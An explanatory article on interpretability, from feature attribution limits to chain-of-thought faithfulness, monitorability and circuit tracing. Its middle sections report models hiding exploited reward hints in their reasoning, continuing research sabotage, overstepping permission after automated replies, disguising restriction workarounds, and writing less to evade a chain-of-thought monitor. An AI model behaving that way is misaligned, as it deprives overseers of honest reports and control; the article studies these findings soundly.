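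Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate. The test can catch maps that ignore the model, but a map can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. For example, a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image model and finds that the maps change a lot, but this doesn't justify its conclusion that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

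### When the methods disagree

The two-drug model has already produced three sets of scores for one patient: 0 and −4, +8 and +4, and 2 and 0. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often methods disagree like this in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One recalled a refused loan where one method scored a bankruptcy as counting towards the refusal and another scored it as counting against it.

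Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. The interviewees had said the raw numbers were not comparable, so the researchers compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk category from seven facts about them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared each method's top 11 words. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both lists.

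How much the methods disagree depends heavily on what counts as a feature. LIME and SHAP rankings of whole patches of a photo had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The measure of agreement can also mislead. The defendants' data has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and an overlap of 60 per cent is not evidence that the methods agree.

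Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the two-drug example, every score is correct for the comparison it makes. SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, and the narrow version of LIME compares the patient with someone who stops one drug. But when a product labels either score "importance", the reader has to guess which comparison was made. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

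*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could help if the training makes the model simpler around each case, because the different questions that the methods answer would then have similar answers. But two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't show that their scores are correct.

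### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one of these problems is inherent in SHAP and integrated gradients, though better software might fix some of the others. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

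Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower a model's output. Take two models, one whose output rises with the feature near the user's case and one whose output falls. Completeness ties each model's scores to its behaviour on the baseline, which may be far from the case. Someone could therefore change both models in that distant region, without changing their behaviour near the case, until the feature gets the same score in both. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the case and any score, there is a model that has both.

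A user who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. The theorem implies that if a rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models from their scores at least 80 per cent of the time, it will also mistake some falling models for rising ones at least 80 per cent of the time (or arbitrarily close to that). The user would do just as well to ignore the score and answer "rising" at random 80 per cent of the time.

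The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes functions made of a few linear pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. It does not apply to linear models, on which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also does not apply to plain gradients for small enough changes, because gradients depend only on the model's behaviour at the case itself.

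The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution scores to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

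These experiments used small networks and judged each feature by changes of up to 10 per cent of its range, so they don't establish how SHAP performs for every purpose. But they do suggest that the theorem matters in practice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that single-feature scores can also fail on extremely simple functions when the features in one group are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features together.

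### When is an explanation informative?

While Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether scores can answer particular questions, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* whether an explanation rules out anything at all. They begin with an explanation that only repeats the model's output. It is perfectly faithful but useless, so faithfulness cannot be the only requirement.

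Their definition, in the version of 30 November 2026, starts from what the recipient already knows, for example that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The model's prediction for one case rules out every function in the class that would have predicted something else. The explanation then rules out any remaining functions that the same method would have explained differently. The functions that are left can produce a certain set of output combinations on a number of other cases drawn at random. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that it makes this set smaller than the prediction alone did. If it is uninformative, every combination that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

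The main result is that the usual explanations are uninformative when the class is rich enough. This holds for gradients when the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable, meaning that it has no jumps or sharp corners, and for SHAP when the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The result also holds for the counterfactual explanations that software produces in practice, which give one nearby input with a different outcome. The theorem covers any finite number of explanations, so collecting them for a thousand cases doesn't help.

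The proof relies on how flexible these classes are. For any function that fits the known prediction and any finite set of new cases, one can alter the function in a tiny region that contains none of those cases so that it yields the required explanation. Its outputs on the new cases stay the same, so the explanation does not constrain what they might be.

Explanations are more informative when the model is known to belong to a simpler class. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in the same final group, or leaf, the same output. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves. The prediction fixes the output of one leaf, so the tree can still give seven other cases any outputs. A counterfactual fixes the output of a second leaf and reduces that number to six, which gives the recipient some information. Likewise, gradients are informative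 if the recipient knows that the function cannot bend or climb too sharply, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

The title of the first version, from September 2025, is therefore too sweeping in two ways. First, simplicity makes an explanation informative only if the recipient knows that the model is simple. Second, one kind of explanation is informative even for very complex functions. If the software guarantees that a counterfactual is the closest input with a different outcome, then every closer input has the same outcome as the original. Ordinary software searches for a close counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest.

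The November 2026 version also changed the definition. The first version counted an explanation as informative only if it reduced the Rademacher complexity of the remaining functions, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Günther and colleagues consider the new definition more intuitive. It is also easier to satisfy, so proving that an explanation fails it is a stronger result. But their conclusions became milder. In the first version, they called current explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. In the new version, they conclude that such explanations are neither wrong nor useless. The old slogan still appears in the programme of NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, where one of the researchers, Ulrike von Luxburg, is due to give a talk on why informative explanations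 "only exist for simple functions".

How much the theorem matters in practice depends mostly on its standard of proof, which counts an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A doctor or a bank might be satisfied with the weaker claim that most trained models with a given score behave in a certain way, which the theorem doesn't address. Günther and colleagues leave that claim to future research, along with text data and language models, since their results cover only tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the weaker claim, and their results are not encouraging for SHAP. Günther and colleagues also note that a model's owner can deliberately make such scores misleading.

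### Using the scores as leads

The strongest case for feature importance scores is their use in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The test accuracy had not revealed this problem, but the training data confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

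The developers could check LIME's output by counting the words themselves, and a wrong lead would have wasted only a few minutes. For this reason, Günther and colleagues accept the methods as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, despite their theorems. An applicant who receives the same scores in a letter usually has no way to check them.

Scientists also use attribution scores to look for hypotheses about the world. If a model predicts a disease well, for example, a protein nobody had suspected may get a high score. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that such a score can suggest a hypothesis but cannot support it alone, even if the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful. A model could forecast rain well from the number of people carrying umbrellas, and a faithful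 explanation would show that it relies on umbrellas, but only evidence from outside the model can show that umbrellas do not cause rain.

Claims about the model itself are easier to check because anyone who can run the model can experiment on it. A developer who sees that drug B has an importance score of zero can remove it from the patient's record and run the model again. The prediction drops from 12 to 8 per cent, which shows that drug B does affect it.

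Kim and colleagues automated this kind of check in their video-game experiment. Their language model drafts an explanation using several tools, including SHAP, and notes what supports each claim. A claim that rests only on SHAP, or on the language model's general knowledge, needs a test. Suppose one claim is that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system can delete the iron from the game and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails. The system runs up to three such tests on each claim.

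The gains were largest for "why" questions, where the tests raised the share of correct predictions that followed from the explanations from 13 to 54 per cent. For questions about what would have to change for the player to act differently, the share rose from 11 to 35 per cent. When the researchers started from identical drafts, testing the claims did better than only reflecting on them in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

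Some of this improvement may come simply from the many extra observations of the player's behaviour that the tests gave the language model. No comparison group received as many observations that weren't aimed at particular claims. The scoring also used edited game states, as the tests did, which probably favours explanations that the system has checked that way. The checking more than doubled the text the language model had to process, from about 15,000 to 39,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question.

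Kim and colleagues also tried three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no tools scored 0.74, and the system that tested its claims scored 0.70. The language model could probably guess what any sensible model would do from common knowledge, such as that past offences predict future ones. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model it is about.

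Running the model on edited inputs requires access to the model, and each run shows only what happens under that edit. Broader claims require more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many it would take to find out whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, assuming its output cannot change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one question about one image, but a computer can do them unattended, and the answer comes with a guarantee that SHAP cannot give.

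## Does a chatbot's account of its own reasoning describe what it did?

A chatbot's account of its own reasoning may be false, because the model produces it the same way it produces any other text, and training can make a sentence likely without making it true. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain sentences, and many models also write out pages of reasoning before they answer. These texts can seem to make importance scores unnecessary because they are easier to read than a table of scores and sound like a person thinking aloud.

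### Reasoning, summaries and answers to "why?"

A language model writes one token at a time, passing the text so far through its layers to produce each one. When it writes a chain of thought before its answer, those steps become part of its input, so the answer can depend on them. But the answer need not depend on them, as the model may have settled on it before writing the first step.

Many products show a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. An accurate summary can still mislead the user if the chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer. When a user asks "why did you say that?", the chatbot writes a new explanation after it has already answered.

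| What the user reads | When the model writes it | Could the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the answer | Yes, but it need not |
| Summary of the chain of thought | After the reasoning it summarises | No, only on the reasoning |
| Reply to "why did you say that?" | After the answer | No |

Since releasing its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, OpenAI has shown ordinary users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. Google and Anthropic switched to summaries for their main models during 2025, while DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full.

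In 2026, outside testers were still getting the full text of models' reasoning by special arrangement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 "with visible reasoning" for ten business days before the model's release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. Nearly all the experiments on faithfulness concern the full text, so their results apply at best indirectly to a summary.

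### Planting a hint

If researchers put something in the prompt that changes a model's answer, they can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). On new questions, the models chose (A) more often, wrote reasoning to support it, and almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

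Those models reasoned in writing only because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to reason in writing at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their written reasoning might be more faithful, since they rely on it more.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked its chain of thought for an acknowledgement that it had used the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

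Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. When the hint was a message implying that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

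Further training that rewarded a model for correct final answers on hard problems made it acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that nevertheless earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent. The second result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to detect this behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

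These percentages depend heavily on the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the earlier experiments, describes a test in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. But that test used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. A low percentage also doesn't mean that most of a chain of thought is false. The test checks only whether the chain of thought omits the hint, which the researchers chose because they expected it to influence the answer.

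The problem also arises with ordinary questions that contain no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on such questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a tidy argument each time, at least one argument was made to fit the answer. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but they were "still not entirely faithful".

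### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need the second half. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models could often still reach the right answer after their reasoning was altered. How often they do so depends on the task as well as the model, so no single faithfulness score describes a model on every task.

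The same approach can test a particular statement in a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions during a security exercise while connected to the real internet. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. If it attacked because it believed this, removing the belief should have stopped the attack. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model carried on, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

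So the attack did not depend on the stated reason, or at least not on that alone. Anthropic also says the model's actions are consistent with it knowing that the internet was real. The edit can't establish that the model knew this, since a model might also attack without having decided whether the internet was real. But a reader of the original transcript would have accepted the simulation as an excuse, and the experiment gives good reason to reject that excuse.

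According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that all of these tests only compare outputs with other outputs, so they measure consistency rather than what happens inside the model. Researchers who measure faithfulness also question their own measures, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing how reliable the existing ones are.

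### How Claude added 36 and 59

Checking a chatbot's explanation against its computation requires a way to observe that computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a substitute model influence one another.

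Researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The graph instead showed two paths running at once, and nothing in it corresponded to carrying a 1. One path worked with rough sizes, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total around 92. The other used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, a fact the model had apparently memorised. Neither path is enough by itself, because the first gives only an approximate total and the second gives only the last digit. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

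Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add, and a pupil could learn from it, but it is a false account of how Haiku got its answer. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many descriptions in its training text of how people add. It learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in its training text described the method it ended up using.

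The model gave that explanation after doing the sum, when asked how it had done it. Lindsey and colleagues also found a chain of thought that misdescribed the model's reasoning. They asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote out steps that led to 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, picking a value for the cosine that would make the later steps come out right. On an easier problem, with a square root it could compute, the written steps matched the graph. The same model can therefore write faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same style, so the reader sees no difference.

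The evidence is limited because a graph describes the substitute model, which might differ from the original. The two cases were also chosen because the method worked on them, so they show that false self-reports happen but provide little evidence of how often.

### Can a model observe its own internal states?

Models may be able to give true reports of their reasoning, even though Haiku's was false. When a model writes a reply, its layers can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation, so it may have access to the information it would need. The summary of an October 2025 paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, reads: "We find evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states."

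A model's self-report can be right by luck, since a model that claims to be thinking about the sea may only be producing the sort of thing people write. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore uses a method called concept injection, which puts a known concept into the model's activations. Lindsey took the activations a model has when it processes text involving some concept, such as words in capital letters, and subtracted the activations for comparable text without it. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey added this to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

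The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model made no false reports in 100 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before the concept had begun to affect what it wrote, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words.

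In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word that didn't fit into the model's output, as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and offer a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make that answer false by changing the state.

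An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), ran a test closer to ordinary use. It trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained other models on the same records to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted themselves more accurately, which suggests that they used information the records didn't contain. This worked only on simple tasks.

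A success rate of one in five shows that a model's statements about itself can sometimes reflect its internal state, but it is far too low to rely on. It also comes from a favourable set-up in which the researcher chose the layer and the strength, and the state was a single strong concept. To explain how it did a sum or reached a decision about a loan, a model would have to report a sequence of steps, which Lindsey's experiments did not test.

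### When the model needs the text

Some researchers think "unfaithful" is the wrong verdict on the hint experiments. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues replied for METR in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). A hint that gives away the answer is so easy to use that the model can do so in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. Planning something complicated is different, because the model may need to write out its reasoning.

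The argument depends on how much a model can compute without writing. Each pass goes through a limited number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it produces the next token. A calculation that needs more steps has to be spread over many tokens, with the intermediate results written in the text. When the METR researchers replaced the easy hints with ones that were hard to decode, the decoding nearly always appeared in the chain of thought.

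This led researchers to separate faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well someone who reads the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. A chain of thought can omit a great deal and still reveal misbehavior. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

In some recent safety tests, a model's reasoning revealed more than its behaviour did. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges, and OpenAI's system card reports that the model often asked the user for permission before doing something questionable. Sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some cases the chain of thought showed that the model had recognised the replies as automated, though its actions alone could have passed for a misunderstanding.

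Anthropic found a gap between written reasoning and output in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. It asked the model to continue work in which an AI had already begun to compromise research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the later of two versions continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The monkfrom.earth blog post *Claude Mythos system card* reports that, in those cases, the reasoning and the output disagreed 65 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, 5 per cent for Opus and 8 per cent for Sonnet.

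A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output shows that the model wrote one thing and did another. If the sabotage was in the reasoning while the output looked innocent, the reasoning was the better evidence. The figures reflect badly on the model's conduct, but whether they count against monitoring depends on which of the two texts was misleading. The blog's conclusion that nobody can trust chain-of-thought reasoning for monitoring therefore doesn't follow.

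### A less informative chain of thought

The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. By September 2026, OpenAI's system card had reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

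OpenAI measures this by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the first model is given a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced its answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the first model took to solve a problem with few possible solutions, or judge whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior when it occurred with how often it correctly rules it out when it didn't, so a monitor that flags every case gets no credit.

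Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning did worse than those that read only Sol's, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but not in two others. One of these used health questions with a patient's opinion planted in them. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent case for them in its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues found much the same in 2023. Astra's final answers to the health questions were more open about the planted opinion than its reasoning was, and cited it more often than Sol's answers did.

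When Astra got round a restriction in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models problems with an instruction such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer, so the text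 did not show how it found the name.

Such control is harmless in a quiz, and disguising reasoning when instructed to is different from choosing to. But OpenAI also found that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less, which occasionally let it avoid detection by a monitor that read only its reasoning.

Models' growing ability to work without written reasoning underlies both changes. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models, including ones that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to reason elsewhere in the reply. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long people need for it, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens METR's argument, though it still holds for tasks beyond the new limit.

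OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems, a specialised monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. So the risk seems greatest for misbehaviour simple enough to need no written plan.

The cause of the fall in monitorability is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, for example by grading it, and that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. It observed that during reinforcement learning Astra gained more control over its reasoning and became better at working without writing out its steps. A commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suspects that the fall has something to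 do with "recurrent depth", a technique new to Astra. The term generally means running the same layers several times before producing a token, which would allow more unwritten steps. The suspicion is therefore reasonable, but settling it would require comparing versions trained with and without the technique.

Anthropic has raised a similar concern about its own model Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage that monkfrom.earth quotes, the company warned that the model's "substantially stronger single-forward-pass reasoning" (what it can work out in one pass through its layers) made it more plausible that the model could plan something misaligned without the plan appearing in its written reasoning.

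*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, in which he writes that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI hopes to reverse the trend in later models and is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything down.

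## How is a claim about a model's internal workings tested?

Researchers have to interpret what a model's activations represent before they can learn much from them, and any interpretation can be wrong. The standard way to test an interpretation is to intervene on the model's internal state.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data, and the output would be "Austin" either way.

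The researchers first looked for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that tend to appear with one recognisable topic. They found features for Dallas, Texas, the word "capital" and being about to name a capital. Their attribution graph for the sentence included a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any changes, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

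The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the last step, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

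If Haiku had still said "Austin", the claim that its answer depended on the Texas features would have failed. "Los Angeles" would also have counted against the claim, by suggesting that the new features merely made Haiku talk about California. The exact answer matters because almost any serious damage to a model could stop it from saying "Austin", but very few changes would make it say "Sacramento".

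The swap doesn't rule out routes other than the one through Texas. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses this shortcut while also reasoning in two steps.

### Finding a feature for Texas

The concept of Texas is hard to find in individual neurons, the basic units of a network, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

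A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many non-zero numbers at once. Each position in the list is a feature. Many features match a topic that people recognise, but nothing in the training requires this, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to name each feature afterwards, usually by reading passages in which it is active.

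A sparse autoencoder breaks down an activation, but it doesn't break down the calculation that turns one activation into the next. For that, Anthropic used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of every MLP while using only a few features at a time. Its training minimises

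Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where yₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l, ŷₗ is the transcoder's version of it, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for readability.

Researchers build the substitute model by replacing the MLPs with the transcoder. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average for each token. Researchers then draw the attribution graph for one prompt and the substitute's next token. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow's weight is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the connection strength, and a feature's total input is the sum of the weights of its incoming arrows.

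Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand to produce the simple Dallas diagram.

### What the graphs leave out

The graph describes the substitute, so its value depends on how closely the substitute resembles the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this on a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that left out the easiest cases. The substitute chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. For Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, which is roughly the share of the MLPs' activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

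To close this gap for a given prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and copy Haiku's attention patterns. The corrected substitute then matches Haiku's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the two models work alike, because the researchers added whatever was needed to produce the match.

Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it. In one example, strange spelling and capitals disguised a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

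Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap in the graph's explanation. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked the "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for adding attention to the graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

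The swap is better evidence than the graph because the researchers made the change in Haiku itself and observed its answer. Still, some of these experiments are easier to pass than others. The way the researchers apply the change almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph, so the real test is the effect further along, above all on the output. The researchers often had to push features well outside their normal range, and they typically used the layer where the change had the greatest effect.

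They also made the same changes in the substitute and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

### Switching parts off and comparing with chance

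Other methods change the model's own parts instead of using a substitute. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average. A part may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could change the model's output simply because the model is in an unnatural state. *Patching* instead uses a value that the part really produces, taken from a run on a different input.

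Researchers call a set of parts that together perform a task a *circuit*. To compare methods for finding circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark from four tasks. In one of them, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave an apple to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". The test keeps the proposed circuit as it is and patches everything else with values from an altered sentence that has a different answer. The circuit's score is

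f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, and "nothing" means that every part has been patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's preference.

A circuit that contains the entire model would score 1 but explain nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore measured f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and calculated its average distance from 1, so the best possible result is 0.

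Circuits chosen at random scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where lower is better. On the Mary and John task with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, the best methods scored 0.01. A method that looks for similarities between the parts' outputs, without intervening on anything, scored 0.83, which is worse than chance. It beat chance on most of the other tests. Without the random circuits, nobody could have told which of its scores were better than chance. The best score on the harder set of school science questions was 0.18, so the methods do less well on more realistic tasks.

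### Models with a known mechanism

A circuit can perform better than chance and still be the wrong one, so researchers who want to check whether a method finds the right circuit need a model whose mechanism they know because they built it in.

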